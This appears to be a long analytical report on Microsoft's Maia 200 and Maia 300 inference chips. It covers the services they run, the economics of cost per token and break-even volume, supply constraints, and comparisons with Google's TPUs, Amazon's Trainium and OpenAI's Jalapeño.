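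No Maia chip appears to have a result in either. Maia 300 cannot have one until Microsoft has working systems, but Maia 200 has been in production for most of 2026. The choice of models would not be an obstacle, since Koparkar lists AgentX results for Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, GLM5.3, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Maia already runs open-source models.

Microsoft's own Hot Chips tests of Maia 200, which ServeTheHome covered, measured individual operations, not how many tokens a complete model produces per watt. The strong matrix results are a good sign for prefill but give little support to a claim about decode.

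Outsiders can't easily test Maia themselves. SemiAnalysis or a university can rent Nvidia GPUs by the hour and test them without asking Nvidia. But Frontier reports that Maia is intended, for now, to power services that Microsoft operates rather than to be rented to Azure customers. A customer could time the answers from such a service, but would not know how many other users shared the chip or how much electricity it drew. A benchmark group would need Microsoft's cooperation to measure a Maia chip's power use.

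## Which Microsoft services will run on Maia, and how many chips is that?

Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, already answers some requests on Maia 200. The plans for Maia 300 are much larger. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, there could be more than a million of these chips in 2027, and they would support Microsoft's "internal AI services".

### What runs on Maia 200 so far

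*Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026) takes most of this timetable from Scott Guthrie's October blog post. Chiappetta also lists Cowork among the services.

| Service or model | What it does | On Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, including features in Teams | Answers questions, drafts documents, summarises meetings | Running |
| Cowork | Carries out office tasks that take many steps | Running |
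| MAI models | Microsoft's own family of AI models | Running |
| OpenAI models on Azure | GPT models that Microsoft hosts | Running |
| GitHub Copilot | Writes, explains and corrects code | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Lets developers choose models and build agents with them | Due by the end of 2026 |

A service described as running on Maia may use the chip very little. Chiappetta called the Copilot workloads "limited" in October, and Microsoft can send some of a service's requests to Maia and the rest to GPUs.

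*Microsoft Unveils Maia 200, A New Inference Accelerator* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported in January that the chip would serve Foundry, Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. Nearly nine months later, Foundry was not yet running on it.

That makes one entry in the table puzzling, because Reuters reports that Maia 200 runs OpenAI models delivered on Azure, but Azure customers normally reach those models through Foundry. The most likely explanation is that Maia was running OpenAI's models to answer requests from Copilot, not from developers.

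Microsoft is installing Maia 200 in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to Times of Oman. Some customers require their data to stay in a particular region, so Microsoft can use Maia for their requests only if that region has the chips.

McCallion lists types of work for Maia 300, not products: reasoning over long contexts, conversations that need quick replies, and long tasks with many steps. Copilot, Cowork and GitHub Copilot each do at least one of these, so they are the obvious candidates to move to the new chip.

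### New models at Ignite

Microsoft released seven new MAI models on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers and developers. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents them as cheap enough to run agents around the clock.

GitHub (2026) added two of the models directly to one of the services due to move to Maia: MAI Code 2, for work such as debugging and changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash, for routine edits. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft also turned the Flash model into MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 products.

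In-house models are easier to move to Maia because Microsoft's engineers can choose a form of attention that the chip handles well and prepare the code before a model comes out. *Microsoft's AI Power Play* (Costa, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the costs of running real services guide changes to both the models and the next chip.

It is less clear which chips run the new models. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, says they are backed by Maia 200, but an independent engineer's review is weak evidence of what Microsoft has installed behind GitHub Copilot. The chip had a low profile at the conference. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) includes Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own general-purpose processor, among the highlights but not Maia. Giard (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, also leaves Maia out of a list of the announcements that seemed important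 to a viewer. Giard was most struck by how many demonstrations showed the number and cost of the tokens an agent had used.

### Why agents suit the chip, if their caches survive

Copilot usually gives one answer to a user's question, while agents such as Cowork and Autopilot call a model repeatedly. Cowork takes on a whole task, such as gathering figures from several files and turning them into a presentation. At Ignite, Microsoft (2026) also introduced Autopilot, which manages recurring work without a prompt at every step.

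Suppose an agent calls the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples 50 times. The first call starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, perhaps a command to open a document, and the tool returns 1,500 more. By the last call, the context has grown to 108,000 tokens.

The model writes 25,000 tokens, 50 times as many as in a 500-token chat answer. But its context averages 59,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a short chat, and the chip rereads the KV cache for every token the model writes. The agent therefore needs almost 3,000 times as much cache reading as the chat.

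The table gives the time the task would take on one chip at peak speed. It leaves out the time spent reading the weights during decode, because many users share that time.

| Work for one agent task | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 35 s | 13 s | 2.6 times |
| Prefill, caches kept between calls | 3.4 s | 2.5 s | 1.4 times |
| Prefill, caches deleted between calls | 97 s | 71 s | 1.4 times |
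| Total with caches kept | 38 s | 16 s | 2.4 times |
| Total with caches deleted | 131 s | 84 s | 1.6 times |

If the system keeps the caches, most of the work is decode and the agent gets nearly the full benefit of the new memory. If it deletes them, total prefill grows to almost 3 million tokens and Maia 300 loses much of its advantage.

An agent's cache takes up 9.7 gigabytes at 59,000 tokens, so one Maia 300 has room for the weights and about 26 such caches. While an agent waits for a slow tool, its cache still occupies that memory, even though the chip is computing nothing for it, unless software moves the cache to the host processor's memory.

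Other services have different needs. Microsoft wrote in January that quick responses matter most for interactive copilots, while bulk summarising and searching depend on total output at a given cost. Copilot does both kinds of work, so some of its requests will gain much less from Maia 300 than an agent would.

The longest agent tasks may also depend on other companies' models for a while. Aleinikov reports that Microsoft has not yet tuned MAI Code 2 for agents that work on their own for long periods.

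### What "primary" could mean

Microsoft says Maia will become the primary inference system for its products, but it has not said what share of requests, computing power or spending that means. The choice of measure makes a big difference.

If Microsoft's products handled 900 million short questions a day, with 500-token answers, and 100 million agent tasks of 25,000 tokens each, agent tasks would account for 10% of requests and about 85% of the tokens written.

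| Meaning of "primary" | The least that Maia would have to do |
|---|---|
| Most requests | Answer 56% of the short questions and run no agents |
| Most tokens | Run 59% of the agent tasks and answer no short questions |
| Most computing power | Use half the electricity that goes to accelerators for these products |
| Most spending | Take half the hardware budget for these products |
| Largest single system | Do more than any other type of chip, possibly less than half the total |

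The test based on requests is easy to pass, because Maia could answer more than half of all requests while producing only 8% of the tokens. GPUs would still do nearly all the computing.

The other measures are closer together. If Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than the GPUs beside it, Maia needs only 42% of the total power to produce half the tokens. Half the spending would be harder to reach if Maia is also cheaper. If a megawatt of Maia costs 30% less than a megawatt of GPUs, an even split of the budget would give Maia 59% of the power and two-thirds of the tokens.

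The weakest definition only requires Maia to have a larger share than each rival individually. Microsoft also uses chips from Nvidia and AMD, so a 40% share could be enough. An even smaller share could be enough if Microsoft counted each generation of Nvidia racks as a separate system.

Foundry complicates all of these measures because it is a Microsoft product whose requests come from other companies' software. Maia has to handle far more work to count as primary if Microsoft includes those requests than if it includes only Copilot and similar services.

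Whether Maia counts as primary depends as much on the date as on the measure. Maia could make up most of the inference hardware Microsoft installs for its products in 2027 and still be a minority of the hardware Microsoft has running, because GPUs from earlier years will remain in use. Microsoft could truthfully call Maia primary under several of these definitions while GPUs still produced most of its tokens.

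### What a million chips would amount to

Each Maia 300 draws up to 1.74 kilowatts with its share of the rack, which gives the scale of the possible 2027 rollout.

| One million Maia 300 chips | |
|---|---|
| Racks | about 10,400 |
| Superpods | about 81 |
| Maximum power of the racks | 1.74 GW |
| Power including cooling and other overheads | 2.2 GW |
| HBM | 288 million GB |

The last power figure again assumes that overheads take a fifth of a site's supply. It helps reconcile Microsoft's figure of a million chips with its figure of "multi-gigawatt" power. A million chips reach that level if Microsoft measures the whole site, but not if it counts only the racks, in which case 2 gigawatts would take 1.15 million chips.

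Installing a million chips in one year would require setting up about 200 racks a week. If deployment began in July, Microsoft would need to set up 400 a week to finish by December. Reuters wrote "potentially more than a million", which allows for a slower start.

The same 1.74 gigawatts could power about 880,000 Nvidia GPUs in GB300 racks. If "primary" means using most of the power behind Microsoft's own AI products, a million Maia chips would qualify only if the other accelerators running those products drew less than 1.74 gigawatts. If it means producing most of the tokens, Maia's claimed 40% advantage would raise that limit to 2.4 gigawatts, or about 1.2 million GB300 GPUs.

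A million chips running the 70-billion-weight model could in theory serve up to 100 million conversations at once, each with 10,000 tokens of context and about 90 new tokens a second. This assumes that every chip is used for decode.

### What could slow the rollout

**Compute chiplets.** A million accelerators need four million compute chiplets made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. If each is a quarter the size of Maia 200, about 280 fit on a standard wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips. At the 81% yield used earlier, one wafer supplies enough for 57 accelerators, so a million need roughly 17,000 wafers. TSMC's largest factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so the quantity looks manageable, but Microsoft needs to have reserved its share well ahead because other companies want the same process for phones, computers and AI.

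**Memory.** HBM4 looks like a tighter limit. Each Maia 300 has eight stacks, and a 36-gigabyte stack typically contains 12 memory chips, so a million accelerators would need 96 million memory chips. If each chip covers about 120 square millimetres, they would take up more than 180,000 wafers even with no defects, about ten times as many as the compute chiplets. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses the same amount of HBM4 as a Maia 300, so Microsoft still has to compete with Nvidia for memory even when it designs its own chip. Microsoft can't easily use fewer stacks, because each one provides an eighth of the bandwidth that justifies the design.

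**Power.** A million chips would draw 2.2 gigawatts, as much as 22 sites with 100-megawatt connections could supply. Microsoft could avoid some of the wait by replacing older hardware. Removing 1,000 racks that each draw as much as a GB300 rack would free enough power for 850 Maia 300 racks, but Microsoft would lose GPUs that it could have rented to customers.

Engineers have to tune each new model design for Maia, and that work loses its value when users move to newer models. In January, the newest OpenAI models Microsoft planned to run on Maia 200 were GPT-5.2. By Ignite, Microsoft AI was comparing its own models with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If tuning took two months after release and a model stayed popular for six, Maia couldn't serve it for the first third of its useful life. Early access to a model would shorten that delay, and Microsoft has early access to its own MAI models.

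A shortage of chiplets, memory or power would reduce the number of racks Microsoft could switch on. A delay in moving models to Maia could leave finished racks with too little work, and Microsoft would have to keep running those models on GPUs.

### Who outside Microsoft can use it

Outside customers can use Maia only through services Microsoft runs, as Frontier reported in October. A Copilot subscriber may already have unknowingly received an answer generated on a Maia 200.

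Foundry would extend this to software developers. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) covers its models, agents, training and governance tools. A developer's program sends a prompt to a model in Foundry and receives the answer, and Microsoft can choose which chip runs the model.

With direct rental, by contrast, a customer would get a machine with Maia chips and could load its own model, but would have to adapt that model to the chip. Microsoft does rent out its own general-purpose processor to Azure customers through the Cobalt 200 virtual machine, which InfoQ lists among the Ignite highlights. But ordinary programs need far less work to move to a new processor than a large AI model does to move to Maia. Costa argues that Microsoft needs Nvidia's chips for this reason, since its customers bring such varied models and software.

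The Reuters report names no outside AI developer that has agreed to rent Maia chips. OpenAI comes closest, since it asked for features in Maia 200 and its models run on the chip, but Microsoft operates those systems. OpenAI has also unveiled its own chip. Costa lists Anthropic among the other companies whose models Microsoft offers. Before an outside company's private model could run on Maia, the company would have to give Microsoft the weights or adapt the model to the chip on its own. Microsoft can move open models to Maia without such an agreement, once the software is ready.

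## Does Microsoft save money by making its own chip?

Microsoft probably saves money if it installs hundreds of thousands of chips and keeps them busy, though far less than Nvidia's profit on a GPU would suggest. Its main public evidence is a claim that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than other hardware. It has not published what Maia 200 or Maia 300 costs to make, so any fuller answer depends on estimates.

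### What goes into the cost of a token

Running an accelerator for a year has four main costs. Dividing their total by the number of tokens the chip produces in that year gives the cost of a token:

cost per token = (hardware + electricity + building + design) ÷ tokens

Hardware is the largest cost. Its yearly cost is the price of the chip plus its share of the rack's price, divided by the number of years the chip stays useful. Wall estimated four or five years for Maia 200, and the figures below use five for both kinds of chip.

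The price of a GPU includes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, has been roughly 70 to 75% in recent years. Nvidia doesn't publish rack prices, but estimates for a GB300 rack commonly range from $3 million to $4 million. At $4 million, each of the 72 GPUs costs about $55,600, including its share of the other rack hardware. If the whole rack carried a 75% margin, it would cost Nvidia $1 million to make, or about $13,900 per GPU.

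Microsoft can't expect to build Maia that cheaply. It buys less memory than Nvidia does, and its suppliers still need to make a profit. A cautious guess is $25,000 per Maia 300, including its share of the rack. Very little of that goes to the four 2-nanometre compute chiplets, which would cost about $530 in total at $30,000 per wafer. Eight HBM4 stacks at $600 each would cost $4,800.

The cost of electricity is easier to estimate. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running a Maia 300 at 1.74 kilowatts all year costs about $1,200. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about $1,500.

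If the site costs $12 million per megawatt of rack power, each Maia 300's share of the building cost is about $20,900. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it would spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15. That cuts the yearly charge per chip from $1,390 to $840, although the building costs the same.

Nvidia's customers pay for its design work through the price of each GPU. Microsoft has to pay for Maia's design itself, however many chips it makes. Estimates put the cost of designing a complex 2-nanometre chip at around $700 million. Software, networking, racks and abandoned designs add to that, so the table assumes $2 billion, spread over a million chips.

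| Yearly cost per accelerator | GB300 GPU | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $11,110 | $5,000 |
| Electricity, with cooling | $1,730 | $1,520 |
| Building | $950 | $840 |
| Design | in the price | $400 |
| Total | $13,790 | $7,760 |

Electricity makes up about an eighth of the total cost for the GPU and a fifth for Maia. Even free electricity would save less than a 20% discount on the GPU rack would.

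Dividing these totals by the number of tokens produced gives a cost per token. In the earlier example with the 70-billion-weight model and 10,000-token conversations, a Maia 300 could produce 9,100 tokens a second at peak. If it averaged a quarter of that over the year, it would produce about 72 billion tokens at 11 cents per million. A GPU with the same output would cost 19 cents per million tokens.

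### How many chips it takes to pay for the design

Designing a chip pays off once the savings on all the chips together exceed the design cost:

break-even number = design cost ÷ saving per chip

Excluding design costs, a GPU costs about $69,000 over five years and a Maia 300 costs about $36,800. If the two do the same amount of work, Microsoft saves about $32,000 per chip and recovers a $2 billion design cost after about 62,000 chips.

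The two most important assumptions are the design cost and how much work a Maia does compared with a GPU. The table varies both.

| Design cost | Maia does 60% of a GPU's work | 75% | 100% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | 153,000 chips | 47,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| $2 billion | 438,000 chips | 134,000 | 62,000 | 44,000 |
| $5 billion | 1.1 million chips | 335,000 | 156,000 | 109,000 |

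If a Maia chip does less than about 53% of a GPU's work, it never pays for itself, because it costs more than the GPU capacity it replaces. Cheaper GPUs also make it harder for Maia to break even. If Nvidia cut its rack prices by a quarter, the break-even number in the central case would rise from 62,000 to about 110,000.

Microsoft might install a million of the chips in 2027. At that volume, even a $5 billion design cost would add only $5,000 to each chip. Whether Microsoft saves money would then depend mostly on how much useful work each chip does.

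Microsoft's claim of 40% more tokens per megawatt implies that one Maia 300 produces as many tokens as about 1.2 GPUs if the comparison was with GB300. If the comparison was with Vera Rubin, the rack power estimated earlier implies a figure of about 0.8 GPUs, though each of those GPUs would probably cost more than a GB300.

### Microsoft's 30% claim

Microsoft claimed in January 2026, and again in July, that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar. If so, the same work would cost about 23% less, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77.

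Dighe and Levin attribute the 30% gain to improvements across software, chips, systems and data centres. Semi Doped's summary of its interview with Dighe credits designing the chip for inference alone. On this account, the gain comes partly from leaving out what only training needs, and the figure doesn't cover the cost of training. The interview also discusses why custom chips are more than a way to avoid a supplier's margin.

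Microsoft compared the chip with the latest hardware in its own data centres but did not say which hardware that was. In July it was still preparing to install Vera Rubin, so it was presumably using an older generation for the comparison. It also did not say whether "dollar" covers only the purchase or also power, buildings and design.

The 30% figure is still a useful check on the estimate above, which gives Maia 300 a 78% advantage in work per dollar if it matches a GPU. The advantage would fall to 30% if the chip did only about 73% of a GPU's work. Higher production costs for Maia, or large discounts on Microsoft's GPUs, could also explain the gap. Although the 30% applies to the older chip, it suggests that the 75% column is safer to rely on than the 100% column, which puts the break-even at around 134,000 chips.

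If Maia 300 also had a 30% advantage, a million chips would cost $7.8 billion a year and replace GPU capacity costing $10.1 billion. Microsoft would save $2.3 billion a year, or nearly $12 billion over five years. Its cloud business had revenue of $214 billion in the year to June 2026, so the saving would add about one percentage point to that business's profit margin.

Changes to models and software can save more than that. Microsoft said on the July call that a small voice model of its own had cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365, its business software, by 89%, and that the throughput of its Copilot workloads had quadrupled since the start of the year. These gains don't require a custom chip, but a custom chip can add to them. If a smaller model cuts the cost of a task from $10 to $1, a chip that does 30% more work per dollar cuts it further, to 77 cents.

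### How the saving compares with capital spending

Microsoft's capital spending covers much more than AI chips, and press reports use figures for different periods. The "more than $175 billion" that Reuters reported alongside the Maia announcement was for calendar year 2026, and Microsoft has since lowered that figure.

| Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| July 2025 to June 2026 (fiscal year 2026) | more than $145 billion |
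| April to June 2026 | $41 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion |
| October to December 2026, forecast | more than $50 billion |
| Calendar year 2026, forecast | about $170 billion |

The fiscal-year total is from Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The latest quarter and both forecasts are from Herrera's *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026).

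Before July, the capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 was $190 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the drop to $175 billion came from accounting and did not change the size of the investment. Microsoft counts finance leases, which resemble purchases, as capital spending, but not operating leases, which resemble rent. One test for classifying a lease is how much of the building's useful life it covers. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so assuming longer building lives meant that some future leases no longer counted as capital spending.

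*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending from July to September, or about $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs. Higher memory and storage prices contributed to that figure. At $25,000 each, a million Maia 300s would cost $25 billion, about 15% of the capital spending forecast for calendar 2026. Even a successful Maia programme would therefore not affect most of Microsoft's capital spending.

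### Why tokens per megawatt matters when electricity is cheap

A chip that does more work per watt saves only a little on the electricity bill. It can be worth much more if the site has no spare power and customers are waiting for capacity.

Suppose Copilot runs on every GPU at a site with a 100-megawatt connection and about 40,000 GPUs. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity costs $70 million a year. Chips that produce 40% more tokens per megawatt could do the same work with 71 megawatts. If Microsoft left the other 29 megawatts unused, it would save $20 million a year.

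Microsoft could instead use the power Maia saves to run 11,600 more GPUs and rent them out, even if no customer rented a Maia chip. At $25,000 a year each, a little under $3 an hour, the GPUs would bring in $290 million a year. After about $130 million for the GPUs and $20 million for electricity, $140 million would remain, seven times the saving from leaving the power unused.

The argument depends on customers wanting the extra capacity, and Microsoft's results suggest they do. In July, Microsoft said extra Azure capacity had been "quickly monetized", and in October its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Herrera reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, however much it uses.

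If supply caught up with demand, most of this benefit would disappear. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026 and expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years. Once it has power to spare, a more efficient chip would save little more than electricity and some of the cost of future buildings.

### What could wipe out the saving

With a 30% advantage, Maia has to be busy almost as often as a GPU to stay cheaper per token. If a lack of work cut its output to 23% below plan, its cost per token would rise to the GPU's level. Microsoft can rent spare GPUs to Azure customers, but it can't yet rent out Maia chips. Demand for an office assistant probably falls at night and at weekends, so Microsoft would need other work for Maia then, such as generating training data.

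A delay reduces how much Maia saves, because newer GPUs do the same job for less. Suppose each year's new GPUs do it for 30% less. A Maia that would have been 23% cheaper than a GPU on its planned launch date would be only 8% cheaper six months later. Maia 200 was at least six months late. Microsoft might also have to use GPUs in the meantime, and for years those GPUs would take up space and power meant for Maia.

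Software costs continue after the chip is finished, because engineers have to tune each new model for it. A team of 500, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $250 million a year. That is $250 per chip when spread over a million chips, but $5,000 per chip, as much as the hardware, when spread over 50,000.

Microsoft must also guess what future models will need. If a chip takes 18 to 36 months to reach data centres and then works for five years, the last models it runs may come out six and a half to eight years after its design began. Techzine doubts that today's chips will still be viable in five years. If a Maia does 75% of a GPU's work, it has to last about 3.4 years to be as cost-effective as a GPU that lasts five.

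Designing chips and models together reduces this risk, because Microsoft can build its own models to suit hardware it already has. Microsoft reported 40% better performance per watt when its MAI models run on Maia 200, though it did not state the baseline. It has less influence over how OpenAI and other developers design their models. If the chip fails, Microsoft should still be able to reuse much of a site for GPUs. Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 uses the same standard rack, power and mechanical design as Azure's GPU systems.

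Low volumes would also weaken Microsoft's position with its suppliers. A working alternative can help it negotiate a better price for GPUs. If Microsoft spent $100 billion a year on them, a 2.5% discount would save $2.5 billion, slightly more than the estimated direct saving from a million Maia chips. But if Maia volumes were low and Microsoft needed extra GPUs quickly, Nvidia would have little reason to offer a discount. Microsoft might also have to pay for wafers and memory it had reserved for Maia and could no longer use.

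## How does Maia 300 compare with the chips of Google, Amazon and OpenAI?

Google, Amazon and OpenAI all plan to deploy new accelerators at about the same time as Maia 300. On paper, Maia 300's memory is slightly faster than that of Google's TPU 8i Max and slower than that of Amazon's Trainium4, and the chip is slower at arithmetic than either. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is hard to compare with Maia 300 because OpenAI disclosed so little about it at launch.

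### The newest chips side by side

The figures for Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which doubled those of the TPU 8i because the Max puts two of these chips in one package. Amazon gives Trainium4's specifications as multiples of those of its current chip, Trainium3. The table takes these multiples from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) and Trainium3's memory figures from NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

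| | Maia 300 | TPU 8i Max | Trainium4 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | OpenAI |
| Main job | Inference | Inference with long contexts | Training and inference | Inference |
| Process | 2 nm | – | – | – |
| Memory | 288 GB | probably 576 GB | 288 GB | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 18 TB/s | about 17.2 TB/s | about 24.5 TB/s | – |
| Peak arithmetic | 13.8 petaflops (FP4) | about 20.2 petaflops (FP4) | about 25 petaflops (probably FP4) | – |
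| Power | 950 W | – | – | – |
| Largest group on one fast network | 12,288 | – (1,152 for the TPU 8i) | 1,152 | – |
| Deployment | from 2027 | "coming soon" | second half of 2027 | from the end of 2026 |
| Who may use it | Microsoft's own services | Google and its customers | Amazon and its customers | OpenAI |

Several rows are less comparable than they look. The TPU 8i Max contains two complete chips, so it may use far more silicon and power than a Maia 300. Its memory capacity is also uncertain, because Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, reports that the memory doubles along with everything else, whereas Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* mentions only a doubling of bandwidth.

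Amazon's tenfold increase in computing performance is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. It is probably FP4, because in December 2025 the company's target for Trainium4 was six times Trainium3's performance in FP4 but only three times in FP8. Trainium3 runs no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, which makes a large FP4 gain easier to achieve.

Microsoft used the same weakness in January, when it advertised Maia 200 as three times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4. In FP8, which both chips accelerate, Maia 200 is only about twice as fast.

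The chips already in service allow a firmer comparison:

| | Maia 200 | Ironwood (TPU) | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 216 GB | 192 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Peak FP8 arithmetic | 5.1 petaflops | 4.6 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Largest group on one fast network | 6,144 | 9,216 | 144 |
| Who may use it | Microsoft's own services | Google and its customers | Amazon and its customers |

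Microsoft's Maia 200 and Google's Ironwood are close to equal, and Amazon's Trainium3 is a smaller chip. Amazon can make up for that by installing more of them if each one is cheap enough.

### Google's TPU: separate chips for training and inference

Google designed its first TPU more than a decade ago for its own work, including voice recognition and translation. In April 2026, it split the eighth and current generation into a training chip, TPU 8t, and an inference chip, TPU 8i. In November it added two systems built from the same silicon. The TPU 8i Max is for long contexts, and the TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated companies that need to keep their data and models isolated during processing.

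Google Cloud still lists all four as "coming soon", and Tom's Hardware notes that Google has given no prices or shipping dates for the two newest. The newest TPU that customers can use is the seventh-generation Ironwood.

The TPU 8i has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as Maia 300 but less than half the bandwidth, at 8.6 TB/s. One reason is that it uses HBM3e, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, while Maia 300 uses the next generation, HBM4. The TPU 8i Max nearly matches Maia 300's bandwidth without the newer memory by joining two chips, which doubles the number of processors.

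Google compensates partly with SRAM. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, three times as much as Ironwood, which lets it keep a larger KV cache on the chip, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The benefit depends on the model. At the 164 kilobytes per token used in the earlier examples, 384 megabytes would hold about 2,300 tokens, or a few pages of text. A model that compresses its keys and values heavily, or spreads them over many chips, could keep much longer conversations in SRAM.

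#### From a torus to Boardfly

Google's older TPUs and the TPU 8t use a network called a 3D torus. Each chip sits in a three-dimensional grid and connects directly to its six nearest neighbours, and the last chip in each row connects back to the first. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between.

This works well in training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. It is slow when any chip may have to send data to any other, as in a mixture-of-experts model. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, so a message to it takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, told ITPro that the default design had supported bandwidth and throughput but not low latency (*Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026).

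For the TPU 8i, Google replaced the torus with a design called Boardfly:

1. Four chips on a board connect directly to one another.
2. Copper cables connect each of eight boards to the other seven, forming a group of 32 chips.
3. Optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light without reading the data, connect up to 36 groups.

That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time. The longest route is seven hops, less than half as many as in the torus, and Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50% lower latency on communication-heavy work. The TPU 8i also has a dedicated circuit for combining partial results, which they say cuts the on-chip delay of this step to a fifth.

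On Maia 300's Ethernet network, a message to another rack passes through the sending rack's switch, the second tier and the receiving rack's switch. That is fewer steps than Boardfly's maximum, but an Ethernet switch may take longer at each step. Without timings for both networks, nobody outside the companies can tell which is faster.

Microsoft's network connects about ten times as many inference chips as Google's. The advantage is smaller than that ratio suggests, because even a model with a trillion 4-bit weights fits on two TPU 8i chips, though with little room left for caches. A larger network mainly gives an operator more freedom to place work and share spare chips.

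#### Selling TPUs to other companies

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents out the chips through Google Cloud. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Some now install TPUs in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware also names Meta as a customer.

Google's best-known TPU customer is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. A deal announced in October 2025 gave Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). That contract covers about as many chips as Microsoft may install in Maia 300's first year. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) describes an investment forecast that would put total TPU volume several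 times higher. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from an investment forecast, but Google is clearly working on a larger scale than Microsoft.

### Amazon's Trainium: more arithmetic, and a separate chip for decode

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began renting out Trainium3 in December 2025. The chip uses a 3-nanometre process, and a full system of 144 chips provides 362 petaflops in FP8, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025). The chip runs finished models as well as training new ones, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, acknowledged in 2025 that its name is misleading, according to Sherwood News's *Amazon rolls out updated Trainium chip, new AI models at re:Invent conference*.

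Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in early December 2026. It now aims for ten times Trainium3's computing performance, up from six, and five times its memory bandwidth, up from four. It also plans to double the memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips.

AI agents contributed to the higher target. 凤凰网 reports that AWS had agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel to reduce the power used by an important arithmetic circuit. Formal checks rejected designs that would give wrong answers, and simulations measured the speed and power of the rest. The agents made the circuit 30% more efficient in less than a week, a task that used to take engineers months.

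The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is falling in Microsoft's chips and rising in Amazon's, so the two designs will be much closer on this measure. Peak FP4 operations per byte of memory bandwidth fall from 1,440 in Maia 200 to 770 in Maia 300, and rise from about 510 in Trainium3 to 1,030 in Trainium4.

Part of the reason is that Trainium4 must also train models, which takes far more arithmetic. Amazon has also built another chip for decode.

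#### Trainium3SR

Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, describes a system in which ordinary Trainium3 chips handle prefill and a new chip with SRAM memory handles decode. AWS demonstrated it with Ergo, its new open model, which generates up to 2,200 tokens a second on the combined system, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone.

A rough calculation suggests that Maia 300 would struggle to match that speed. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 550 gigabytes, and the chips must read 27.5 gigabytes of them for each token. A tray of four Maia 300s could do that in 0.38 milliseconds. If Ergo had 80 layers and the chips exchanged results as slowly as in the earlier example, communication would add 0.64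 milliseconds. The tray would then generate about 980 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of Trainium3 but less than half that of Trainium3SR. Speculative decoding could raise Maia's speed, although Amazon may already use it to reach 2,200 tokens a second.

The disadvantage of SRAM is that each chip holds little of it. Storing Ergo at Maia 200's 272 megabytes per chip would take about 2,000 chips. An SRAM system therefore needs many processors for each copy of a model and has little room for long conversations. It makes sense for customers who will pay extra for speed, such as programmers waiting for an agent, but makes much less sense for bulk work. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and Amazon plans to add capacity over the next few months.

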